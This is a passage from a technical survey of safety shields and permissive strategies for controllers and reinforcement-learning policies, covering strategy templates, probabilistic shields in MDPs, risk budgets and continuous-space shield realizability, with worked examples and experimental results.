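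Anand and colleagues tested over 200 games with randomly chosen faulty edges. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges were faulty, and the conflicts that did arise affected very few states. Real faults are less evenly spread. For example, a broken parking brake removes the option of waiting in every state at once, which is harder to work around than losing the same number of edges at random.

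### When both sides move at once

In the games so far, the controller and the environment take turns, but two robots in a warehouse move at the same time. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to simultaneous moves. In its main example, a robot has to enter a green region while a second robot is elsewhere. In each round, each robot moves clockwise or anticlockwise without knowing the other's choice. The second robot can counter any fixed plan every time, but if the first robot chooses its moves at random, it eventually succeeds with probability one.

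The rules therefore have to constrain probabilities instead of edges. A live rule requires the controller to give some probability to the actions that could bring progress, whatever the opponent does. The template also requires these probabilities to have an infinite sum over time, so that they don't shrink too quickly. For example, a robot that takes an action with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on is certain to take it eventually. If the probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their sum is only 1/2, and the robot has a 58% chance of never taking the action. For actions that must stop, the sum of the probabilities has to be finite.

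Simultaneous templates cover fewer objectives than the turn-based ones: avoiding bad states, visiting a set again and again, and eventually staying in a set. Their conflicts are also more visible. On four games with at least 20 states each, the researchers added one to three random objectives and counted conflicts over 100 samples per setting. Adding one "again and again" objective to another caused a conflict in up to 36% of samples. "Eventually stay" objectives caused more conflicts. These figures are not comparable with PeSTel's record of no failures, which counts only whether the final winning region was complete after any repairs.

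The extra freedom lets a robot adapt at runtime. In the two-robot example, the first robot can record how often the other moves clockwise and adjust its own probabilities within the template. A robot that always gives both directions equal probability needs about three steps to reach its goal. In 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, the adaptive robot was often noticeably faster against an opponent with a fixed habit.

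### From rules to action probabilities

A template still leaves open whether a robot at A should go to B now. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields (STARs), which settle this by adjusting the policy's own probabilities. The shield treats the policy as a black box, but it needs the probability $\mu(a)$ that the policy gives each action, not just the action it picks.

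The shield counts how often the system has used each finitely-often action. For each live group, it also counts how many times the system has been in a position to use the group since it last did so. With $c_a$ and $c_H$ for these counts, the shield changes the probabilities to

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is forbidden} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is a finitely-often action} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

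It sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Then it removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again. When the *enforcement parameter* $\gamma$ is small, the policy behaves almost as before, and when it is large, the shield soon takes over.

In the patrol game, suppose the policy waits at A with probability 0.9 and goes to B with probability 0.1, and let $\theta$ be 0.05. The formula gives these results:

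| $\gamma$ | Average number of waits before going to B | Most waits possible |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 9 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 170 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 17 |

The shield therefore limits waiting, even though the specification and the template set no limit. The limit depends on the policy as well as on $\gamma$ and $\theta$. In the settling game, a policy that goes to B half the time can make at most five trips with $\gamma = 0.1$, and 48 with $\gamma = 0.01$. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the system runs, for example to send a robot to its charging station urgently when its battery is low.

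Because STARs subtract from the weight of a finitely-often action, its probability reaches zero after a finite number of uses. An earlier scheme, proposed by Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, instead multiplies the action's weight by a constant below 1 each time the controller uses it. They conclude that the controller uses the action infinitely often with probability zero. This does not follow, because the weight stays the same between uses, so a robot that keeps returning to A will eventually go to B again. If the constant is 1/2 and both actions start with equal weight, the robot takes on average 2 decisions at A until its first trip, then 3, 5, 9 and 17 until the next ones. The trips become rare but never stop, which violates the settling objective.

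The designer can have STARs treat randomness in the environment as an opponent or as chance. If the corridor door jams at random, an opponent could keep it shut forever, so no strategy is certain to reach B. If the jams are treated as chance, the robot eventually gets through with probability one. Both versions need only the list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

### How much reward the shield costs

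Anand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough $\gamma$ keeps the loss of reward below any chosen positive limit. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the main condition is that the controller can win from every state. A small $\gamma$ barely changes the beginning of a run, when the controller collects most of the reward.

The result for long-run average reward needs more. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ such that

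$$\mathrm{Avg}(\text{shielded policy}) > \mathrm{Avg}(\text{original policy}) - \varepsilon,$$

provided that the objective is to visit some set of states again and again, the controller can win from every state, and every state is reachable from every other. The last condition ensures that the robot can get back to where it earns its reward. If the patrol led through a one-way door, a single visit might cut it off from the reward for good, however small $\gamma$ is. For general parity objectives, the controller must also be able to reach a better even priority from every state with an odd one.

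The theorem is weaker than it seems. As the paper points out, if every state is reachable from every other, a policy that gives each action some positive probability will eventually visit every state, so it satisfies the objective with probability one even without a shield. In this setting, STARs add control over how often the visits happen, which matters because an unshielded policy may visit its goal very rarely.

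The experiments test this on FactoryBot, a benchmark in which a robot moves through a randomly generated grid with walls, between 5 by 5 and 13 by 13 cells. Its policy maximises average reward and does not account for a second region that the robot should keep visiting. This region is close to the rewards in 194 of the 383 grids, at 10 to 20% of the grid's width, and far away in the other 189, at 70 to 90%. The researchers ran the robot for 100,000 steps in each grid and compared STARs with a naive method that adds random noise to the policy.

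At similar levels of reward, the robot visited the region much more often with STARs than with the naive method. Under the naive method, it roamed the whole grid and reached the region by accident, and adding more noise never raised the frequency of visits above a very low level. Increasing $\gamma$ led to more visits but less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far from the rewards. The comparison includes no other shield because the tools for the closest existing methods were not accessible.

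### What an override does to the policy's next inputs

After an override, the policy has to act from a state that its own action did not produce. If it rarely reached that state in training, its output may be close to arbitrary. The guarantee still holds because the shield checks the next action too, but the robot may perform worse and overrides may become more frequent. A policy that acts badly in unfamiliar states proposes more forbidden actions, and each replacement can take it to another unfamiliar state.

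STARs depend on the policy more than a simple post-shield does, because they use its probabilities as a guide to which actions earn reward. Those probabilities carry little information in states the policy was not trained on. If the policy puts all its probability on a forbidden action, the formula has nothing to rescale, so the paper adds a small amount to every action's probability beforehand. Unless a counter favours one of the allowed actions, the shield then picks among them at random, which is safe but ignores the task.

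Suppose, for example, that the shield sends a robot away after every 200 moves of useful work. If the trip and the return take 10 moves, the robot spends about 95% of its time working. If the policy has never learned the way back and wanders for 200 moves, that falls to 50%. To get back to 95%, the robot would have to work for 3,800 moves between trips, 19 times as many as before. The theorem about average reward still holds because some $\gamma$ is small enough, but that $\gamma$ may be too small to be useful.

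FactoryBot is weak evidence on this point because its largest grid has only 169 cells, so a policy can easily learn what to do in all of them. In a second, more relevant experiment, the researchers trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft safely anywhere, then used STARs to make it land on a marked pad. They published recordings but no success rates for this experiment. Neither experiment includes a policy trained under the shield, so the experiments do not show how much such training would have helped.

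The alternative is to restrict the policy from the start of training. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) first computes a permissive strategy and removes from the game every move the strategy does not allow. The policy then learns by trial and error in the remaining game, where every play satisfies the specification. No actions need to be overridden at deployment, and if the model is correct, the policy encounters the same kinds of states as in training.

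The policy's reward depends on how permissive the strategy was. In one example from Wen and colleagues, two robots take turns moving on a 3 by 3 grid. The first must avoid collisions and keep returning to either of two corners, and it earns a reward whenever it stands diagonally to the other robot. The highest possible total is 10 because later rewards count for less. Wen and colleagues compared a permissive strategy that has no memory with strategies that use a counter to limit the number of moves between corner visits.

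| Strategy | Best reward learned | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| no memory | 5.74 | 10 s |
| counter up to 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| counter up to 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| counter up to 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

The strategy without memory is permissive, but the robot loses over 40% of the possible reward under it. Higher limits recover nearly all of the lost reward, but they give the policy more states to learn, and training takes up to 28 times as long.

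If the owner adds a rule or an actuator fails, a policy trained in this way no longer matches the allowed moves, and the engineers have to retrain it or accept overrides after all. If the owner relaxes a rule instead, the policy has no experience of the states that become available. Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy inside the winning region, under a safety shield, and leaving the liveness rules to STARs at deployment. The policy then learns to work within the limits that are least likely to change, although a new liveness rule can still send it to parts of the winning region that it has hardly visited.

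## What happens when failure can only be made unlikely?

Shields for safety objectives don't account for how likely a violation is, so in the five-state game the robot may never enter the crossing E. Suppose engineers find that one trip in a thousand across E ends in a collision. The building's owner might accept a few crossings and require only that the probability of ever colliding stays below 1%. The robot could then cross ten times, at a total risk of 0.996%, but an eleventh crossing would exceed the limit.

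A limit of this kind is often the only option. If a forklift could hit the robot anywhere, even once in a million hours, every state has a path to a collision, and the procedure that removes losing states removes them all. In less extreme cases, a few risk-free actions remain. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy trained only for reward in a 15-cell corridor with some slippery cells and a pit to avoid. A shield that allowed only the safest actions accepted just 2% of the policy's choices.

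Both examples are *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), models in which an action can lead to different next states, each with some probability. The results below assume that engineers know these probabilities, although in practice they usually have to estimate them.

### Allowed sets under a limit

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) computes a *set-valued policy*, which gives each controller state a set of allowed actions. It does this for *stochastic games*, in which the controller, an adversarial environment and chance all influence the next state. An MDP is the special case with no adversary. The policy is *sound* if a given requirement holds whichever allowed actions the controller picks and whatever the environment does. The requirement can limit the probability of an event, such as a collision, or an expected total, such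 as time or energy.

In their main example, a robot has to reach the last of four locations. A second robot can get in its way when it moves east, and the move may then fail. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east and then south takes 5. Ordinary synthesis returns the shorter route. Under a limit of 5 expected moves, the robot can keep both directions open at the start, because no way of choosing between them takes more than 5 moves on average. The policy disallows only a move north from the location the robot reaches by going south. With a limit of 16 expected moves, it can allow that too.

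Like Bouyer and colleagues, Dräger and colleagues score policies by penalties for disallowed actions, but they offer two ways of adding them up. A *static* penalty counts each disallowed action once, while a *dynamic* penalty also accounts for how likely the controller is to reach the state where the action is missing. In a case study on placing services on cloud servers, the dynamic penalty was just 0.001 because the controller lost options only in unlikely situations.

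A designer can protect particular options by setting higher penalties for blocking them. Dräger and colleagues did this for the two most efficient data sources in a phone app that monitors share prices. The resulting policy always leaves at least two sources open in case one fails, and still keeps the expected response time within a set limit. In another case study on household energy use, lowering the permitted probability of breaking the protocol from 10% to 1% raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

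Finding the best policy is much harder than in a safety game. In a safety game, an action that stays in the winning region is acceptable whatever else the controller may do, so the algorithm can judge each action separately. Under a numerical limit, all the allowed actions count toward the same total, so it has to judge them together. Dräger and colleagues prove that permissive synthesis is NP-hard by encoding the knapsack problem, in which items compete for limited space, with penalties as weights and rewards as values. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in all cases.

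In practice, an optimisation program solves the problem, using a yes-or-no variable for each action. This worked on models with up to about 100,000 states. For an investment model with 21,593 states, the search took 209 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to find a single strategy. The solver finds better and better policies as it runs, and all of them are sound, so an engineer can stop it early.

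#### Choosing the set at random

A policy can be more permissive if it chooses its allowed sets at random. Suppose a robot can leave a building through a checkpoint or a side door, and must use the checkpoint with probability at least 1/2. A fixed set cannot include the side door, because the robot could then use it every time. But the policy can depend on a coin toss, allowing only the checkpoint on heads and both exits on tails. Even if the robot takes the side door whenever it can, it uses the checkpoint half the time. If blocking the side door carries a penalty of 1, randomizing reduces the expected penalty from 1 to 0.5, though the robot still has only one exit when the coin lands heads.

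With randomised sets, a best policy may not exist. In the patrol game, for example, the policy could forbid waiting at A with probability 1/100 each time. The robot would then eventually go to B with probability one, and the static penalty would be 0.01. Lowering the probability to 1/1,000 reduces the penalty further, but at zero the robot could wait forever. The best known upper bound on the problem's difficulty also rises from NP for fixed sets to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps not in a reasonable time.

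### Why a threshold at each state gives no overall guarantee

The simplest way to build a shield for an MDP is to compare each action with the safest one in the same state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced this approach, and operators can change the threshold while the system runs. Write $V_{\min}(s)$ for the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ for the lowest one after taking action $a$ there. In the version that Heck and colleagues analyse, a *δ-shield* passes $a$ if

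$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 1$ it passes only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it passes everything.

One of their examples shows why this gives no guarantee for a whole run. A robot takes three steps. At each of the first two, it can be careful, which carries no risk, or take a chance, which carries a 10% risk of failure. The third step always carries a 10% risk. The limit on the risk of failure over the whole run is 20%.

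| First step | Second step | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 10% |
| careful | risky | 19% |
| risky | careful | 19% |
| risky | risky | 27.1% |

At both steps, the risky action raises the lowest achievable failure probability from 10% to 19%, so the δ-shield treats the two steps alike. If $\delta$ is at most 0.526, it allows both risky actions and the robot can exceed the limit. If $\delta$ is higher, it blocks both, even though one would have been acceptable. A shield with memory can do better by allowing the second risky action only if the robot was careful at the first step.

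The comparison also fails when the safest action carries no risk. $V_{\min}(s)$ is then zero, so for any positive $\delta$ the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, however small. An additive rule, which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, avoids this but still evaluates each state separately.

### Two branches and one limit

Memory solves the three-step example if the policy does not choose at random, because both risks lie on the same path. Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. Their counterexample has two moves. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to the left or right half of a warehouse, each with probability 0.5. On either side, the robot can take a slow, safe route or a fast route that always ends in a crash. The crash probability may be at most 0.5.

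| Route on the left | Route on the right | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0 |
| fast | slow | 0.5 |
| slow | fast | 0.5 |
| fast | fast | 1 |

The first three policies are safe and the last is not. An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave every policy that is already safe unchanged. No shield can do both:

1. Take the policy that chooses the fast route on both sides. A safe shield has to change at least one of its choices.
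2. Suppose the shield changes the choice on the left. It then also changes it for the policy that is fast on the left and slow on the right, because the two policies have behaved identically up to that point. But this second policy is safe, so the shield should have left it alone.
3. Suppose instead that the shield leaves the choice on the left unchanged. It then has to change the one on the right, so it also interferes with the policy that is slow on the left and fast on the right, which is safe too.

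The theorem holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, for example, suppose the robot crashes immediately with probability 0.05, goes left or right with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise finishes safely. The total probability of a crash stays within the limit only if the robot is slow on at least one side, or if it mixes the two routes to the same effect. With a limit of 0, there is no conflict, and the ordinary shield is both safe and most permissive.

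In the settling game, no most permissive strategy exists because the robot can always put off its last visit to B. The obstacle here is different, since the run ends after two moves and the objective is only to avoid a bad state. Recording more of the past doesn't help either. Heck and colleagues let their shields use the whole history and the probabilities that the policy gave to each action, but if the robot goes left, this record doesn't show what its policy would have done on the right.

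So whether the fast route is acceptable on the left depends on what the policy does on the right, because the limit applies to the whole policy. The same happens with more realistic numbers. Suppose the fast route ends in a crash 10% of the time and the limit is 5%. In 1,000 trips, using it on one side causes about 50 crashes, which is just within the limit, and using it on both sides causes about 100. If each half of the warehouse has its own supervisor, each could check that ordering the fast route is acceptable if the other side stays slow. If both gave the order, they would break the limit, although neither would see anything wrong on their own side.

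A set-valued policy like those Dräger and colleagues compute avoids this problem because it is sound for every combination of allowed actions. The two supervisors could use any allowed action without consulting each other. But if the policy's sets are fixed, it has to close the fast route on at least one side, and which side depends on the penalties. If the penalties are equal, there are two best policies, and neither allows everything that the other does.

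### Making assumptions about the other branch

Since a shield observes only one branch, it has to assume something about the rest. Heck and colleagues first describe two extreme assumptions.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy takes the safest possible actions everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the observed path. Let $\nu$ be the limit, $s_k$ the state after $k$ steps, $d_{k+1}$ the policy's probabilities for its next action there, and $\Pr(h_k)$ the probability of reaching that point by the observed path. The shield passes a choice as long as

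$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr) \le \nu - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

In the warehouse, the fast route on the left adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies on the right, so the shield also allows a policy that is fast on both sides, even though that policy always crashes. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that a safe policy could have made the choices on the observed path.

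The shield can also fail in the three-step example if the policy chooses at random. Suppose the policy tosses a coin at the first step and always takes the risk at the second. The running total reaches 0.0855 along the path with two risky steps and 0.09 along the other. Both are below the permitted limit of 0.1, so the shield allows every action, but the failure probability is 23.05%. The coin toss creates two branches, and the shield checks each as if the other were safe. This matters for learned policies because many choose actions at random.

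The *pessimistic shield* instead assumes that the policy does the worst it can everywhere else. It measures how much safer the observed choices are than the worst possible ones, and allows a risky choice only once this margin is large enough. It is always safe, but it blocks more than necessary. In the warehouse, it blocks the fast route on both sides. In the three-step example, it lets the robot take the second risk after a careful first step but blocks the first risk even if the policy would have been careful afterwards, although both policies fail with probability 19%.

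*Saturated shields* lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. The warehouse has infinitely many of them, because a shield can let the robot take the fast route on the left with probability up to $p$ and on the right with probability up to $1 - p$, for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

| Shield | Fast route on the left | Fast route on the right | Highest crash probability |
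|---|---|---|---|
| optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| saturated, $p = 1$ | allowed | blocked | 0.5 |
| saturated, $p = 0$ | blocked | allowed | 0.5 |
| saturated, $p = 1/2$ | up to half the time | up to half the time | 0.5 |

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit that some policy can meet. Their general proof does not show how to compute one, so they approximate it from records of the policy's choices. The *offline shield* starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the policy's choices and adds each one unless the worst policy it would then allow would exceed the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If the fast route on the left comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one on the right.

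The *online shield* needs no log in advance. It blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it and reconsiders that choice after the run ends. If it reconsidered immediately, it could approve the fast left route in a run that goes left and the fast right route in a run that goes right. Each approval would look correct given the choices recorded so far, but the robot would crash in every run.

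The last construction, the *memoryless shield*, applies the offline method to states instead of histories. It needs less data because a decision about a state applies regardless of how the robot got there, but it cannot account for whether the robot has already taken a risk.

### How much the shields allowed

The experiments compare these shields on the corridor, a battery-powered power manager that serves requests, and two drone-delivery grids, the larger of which has about 87,000 states. Each model has three policies: one that seeks only reward, one trained to be cautious, and one that acts at random. Each cell in the table gives the reward-seeking policy's failure probability, followed by the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

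| Shield | Corridor, limit 10% | Power manager, limit 5% | Small drone grid, limit 20% | Large drone grid, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% / all | 47.9% / all | 24.0% / all | 91.2% / all |
| safest actions only | 0% / 2% | 0% / 77% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 16% |
| additive δ-shield | 0% / 2% | 47.9% / all | 24.0% / all | 13.9% / 92% |
| optimistic | 10.1% / 21% | 16.1% / all | 24.2% / all | 58.6% / 97% |
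| pessimistic | 0% / 2% | 0% / 77% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 16% |
| online | 10.0% / 20% | 4.7% / 84% | 16.0% / 54% | 19.7% / 73% |
| offline | 10.0% / 20% | 5.0% / 85% | 20.0% / 66% | 20.0% / 74% |
| memoryless | 0% / 2% | 4.4% / 84% | 5.4% / 24% | 0% / 16% |

The pessimistic shield allowed no more choices than the shield that allows only the safest actions, so its guarantee brought no practical benefit here. The offline shield used almost the whole risk allowance and allowed over four times as many choices on the large drone grid. The online shield came close to the offline shield without any earlier data.

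The additive δ-shield behaved erratically. On the large drone grid it allowed 92% of choices and stayed within the limit, a better result than any guaranteed shield achieved. On the power manager it blocked nothing. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, policy and limit. An engineer who could test the finished system might still prefer it in some cases, but would have to repeat the tests after every change to the policy.

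The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while most of the others come from model checking, which is exact. This difference probably explains why the power manager appears to fail less often with the optimistic shield than with no shield, even though the shield blocked none of the power manager's choices. The optimistic shield's true failure rate may be higher than the table shows.

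Memory usually helped, but not always. For the randomly acting power manager with a limit of 5%, the memoryless shield allowed 99% of choices and the offline shield only 84%. The offline shield has to approve each history separately, and a random policy keeps producing new ones. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million steps of data, but 40,000 steps usually brought them close to their final level. The online shields handled at least 700 choices per second and used less than 500 MB of memory, so computation isn't a serious obstacle for models of this size.

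### Dividing the risk in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that the policy reveals only what it wants to do now. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require more. Their shield gives the current state a *safety level* $q$, the highest failure probability still permitted from there. When the policy chooses an action $a$, it also has to choose a level $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts a single action if

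$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha(s') \ge V_{\min}(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. For a random choice, the first condition applies to the average over actions. In practice, the shield uses a slightly cautious estimate of $V_{\min}$.

In the warehouse, the policy starts with a risk level of 0.5 and has to divide it between left and right before the robot goes either way. It can assign 1 to one side and 0 to the other, which allows the fast route only on the first side. It can also assign 0.5 to each and take the fast route half the time on either side. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1, which is above the starting level. The policy therefore has to set the shield's allowed risk in advance even for the branch that the robot doesn't enter.

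*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a generalised version of the shield, which also covers uncertain probabilities, admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, whose shields work without a commitment from the policy about how it will divide the risk. Because this shield needs that commitment, engineers can't simply place an existing policy behind it. They have to train the policy to divide the risk, or add a component that does so.

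*ProSh* (2025) applies risk budgets to policies that learn without a model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component estimates the remaining risk. Its theory mainly covers deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible next state, so the policy does not have to divide its budget between chance outcomes.

The commitment also limits what anyone can change later. Suppose the policy has assigned the whole allowance to the left, and the dispatcher sends the robot to the right. An operator there can't choose the fast route, even though the robot will never use the left's allowance in this run. If the system always moved the unused allowance to the side the robot was on, the robot could again crash every time. To keep the fast route available on both sides, the policy has to reserve part of the allowance for each from the start.

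## Can an allowed set be represented when actions cannot be listed?

At loading bay A, the robot's allowed set has two members, "wait" and "go to B", and the controller can store them as a list. With a list, software can do four things:

1. test whether a proposed action is allowed,
2. find one allowed action,
3. find the allowed action nearest to the one the policy proposed,
4. show the whole set to someone.

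Each of these takes one pass through the list, so there is little reason to distinguish them. But no such list exists for a drone's motor settings or for the text a language-model agent enters into its tools. Language models build text from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need $10^{88}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

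When actions cannot be listed, it can be easy to test whether an action is allowed but very hard to find an allowed one, or the reverse. If the action is to enter the six-digit code that opens a lock, testing a code takes one attempt, but finding the right one may take a million. For a car, finding an allowed action is often easier than testing one. Braking may always be acceptable, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular swerve is safe.

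### Sets described by formulas

A single inequality can describe infinitely many actions. If a robot may drive at any speed below 0.3 metres per second, "speed < 0.3" represents the allowed set exactly. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as □ for "always" and ○ for "at the next step". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from formulas that combine these operators with comparisons between numbers. In their main example, the environment picks a number $x$ at each step and the controller answers with a number $y$. The specification has two rules:

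- $\Box[(x < 10) \to \bigcirc(y > 9)]$: whenever $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9.
- $\Box[(x \ge 10) \to (y \le x)]$: whenever $x$ is at least 10, the present $y$ must not exceed it.

The allowed set depends only on the last two inputs, so four rows describe it completely:

| Previous $x$ | Present $x$ | Allowed $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10 | below 10 | any number |
| at least 10 | at least 10 | $y \le x$ |
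| below 10 | below 10 | $y > 9$ |
| below 10 | at least 10 | $9 < y \le x$ |

Suppose the last two inputs are 5 and 10, and the policy proposes 11. The last row applies, so $y$ must be above 9 and at most 10. If $y$ has to be a whole number, 10 is the only value the shield can use to replace 11.

To compute such a shield, Rodríguez and colleagues turn the specification into a finite game:

1. Replace each comparison, such as $y > 9$, with a variable that is either true or false.
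2. For each kind of input, work out which combinations of true and false the controller can bring about. If all numbers are whole and $x$ is below 10, for example, no $y$ is both above 9 and at most $x$.
3. Solve the resulting finite game.
4. At runtime, translate the policy's number into true and false values and check whether the game allows that combination. If it doesn't, pick an allowed combination and have a solver find a number that fits.

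For a safety objective, this can give the most permissive shield, but engineers usually use a less permissive one. Step 2 is faster if the algorithm ignores inputs that leave the controller extra choices. With whole numbers, the controller can pick a $y$ above $x$ but no higher than 9 after an input of 0, but not after an input of 9. The faster version treats both inputs alike, so if the policy outputs 2 after an input of 0, the shield may replace the 2 even when the 2 breaks neither rule.

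A solver can also search for the allowed number closest to the policy's proposal. On 13 small test specifications, finding any safe output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, and finding the nearest one took about 0.171. The difference can be much larger for a robot with many sensors.

### Will there always be an allowed action?

A formula for the allowed actions can describe an empty set without anyone noticing. This cannot happen if the specification is *realizable*, meaning that the controller can satisfy it whatever inputs the environment chooses. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check for realizability before deployment. They treat the sensor readings and the shield's memory as inputs chosen by the environment, so a specification that passes has a safe action for every combination of the two.

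Whether a shield exists can depend on whether actions must be whole numbers. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use an example in which the environment sets $x$ and the controller sets $y$. If $x < 2$, the next $y$ must be above 1, and if $x \ge 2$, the present $y$ must be below $x$. When the environment sets $x$ to 1 and then 2, the controller needs a whole number between 1 and 2, so no shield exists. If the controller could output fractions, 1.5 would work. If a motor accepts only whole steps but an engineer models its settings as continuous, the engineer could therefore prove that a safe action exists when the motor can't perform one.

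Realizability is *undecidable* for some classes of specification, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for every formula. This happens when formulas can use an operator that looks up a value from the step before. The natural description of a moving robot needs this operator, because it says that the robot's present position equals its previous position plus its previous movement. A formula can apply the operator repeatedly and so refer arbitrarily far into the past, which takes unlimited memory.

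Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by looking ahead instead of back. Let $x$ be the robot's position, $a$ its movement and $r$ a region of the floor. Their formula requires that if $x + a$ lies in $r$ now, then $x$ lies in $r$ at the next step. This is enough for a rule such as "do not return to the same region within the next ten steps", because the rule covers finitely many regions and a finite period. They call the formulas that can be rewritten in this way the *anticipation fragment*, and prove that realizability is decidable for them.

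The rewriting works only if the present state and action determine the next value of everything the look-back rules mention. Other inputs, such as a wind sensor reading, can be unpredictable. The proof covers conditions on one predicted value at a time, such as $v < 10$, but not comparisons between two predicted values. Kim and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended to such comparisons.

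### A robot that chooses its speed and turn

Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot measures the distance to obstacles in 23 directions with a laser scanner, then chooses how far to turn and how far to drive. One rule forbids a right turn if an obstacle is too close on certain sides. Another limits forward movement. For an obstacle at distance $l$ and angle $\theta$ after the turn, it requires

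$$l\,|\cos\theta| \le \tfrac{W}{2} \;\to\; a + H < l\,|\sin\theta|,$$

where $W$ is the robot's width, $a$ the forward movement and $H$ the scanner's offset. In words, if the obstacle lies in the robot's path, the robot has to stop short of it. The angle depends on the turn, so the shield can't fix separate ranges for turning and driving. It has to treat the two numbers together.

Another rule forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain period. Without it, the robot often avoided obstacles by moving back and forth until time ran out. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision. Each figure is an average over 500 runs.

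| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Same rules, nearest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Expert A without laser data | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

For the four policies with working sensors, substituting the nearest safe turn added at most two percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. For the policy without laser data, it added 22 points. That policy still receives the target's position, so its proposals contain useful information about direction even though many of them lead into obstacles. A shield that substitutes any safe action discards this information. The remaining 1% of collisions came from obstacles that the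 laser beams missed, so the proof held only for the measured distances.

Finding the nearest safe action also takes longer than finding any safe action, so the shield gives the optimiser a time limit and uses any safe action from the solver if the optimiser doesn't finish. Realizability guarantees that a safe action exists, but not that a moving robot will receive it before the next step. Kim and colleagues do not claim that their method runs in real time, and they list the time needed to produce a safe alternative as an open problem.

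They also compared the realizability check with ordinary testing. The shield divides the possible actions into a grid to decide what counts as repeating an action. With a grid size of 3 and a memory of 100 steps, the robot ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With a grid size of 30, it never ran out, but the check showed that the specification was still unrealizable. Seeing no failures in 500 episodes is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%. However, the check may be too strict, because it also counts states that the shielded robot can never reach.

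### Finding out why no shield exists

When a specification fails the check, the engineer needs to know which situation causes the trouble. The 2025 work on unrealizability searches for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible response. For two steps, it asks a solver whether

$$\exists x_0, x_1\; \forall y_0, y_1\; \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1),$$

where $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ are the requirements at the two steps. In the whole-number example, the solver can answer $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 2$. This is an *unconditional* explanation because the environment never has to react to the controller. In a *conditional* explanation, the environment's later moves depend on what the controller has done.

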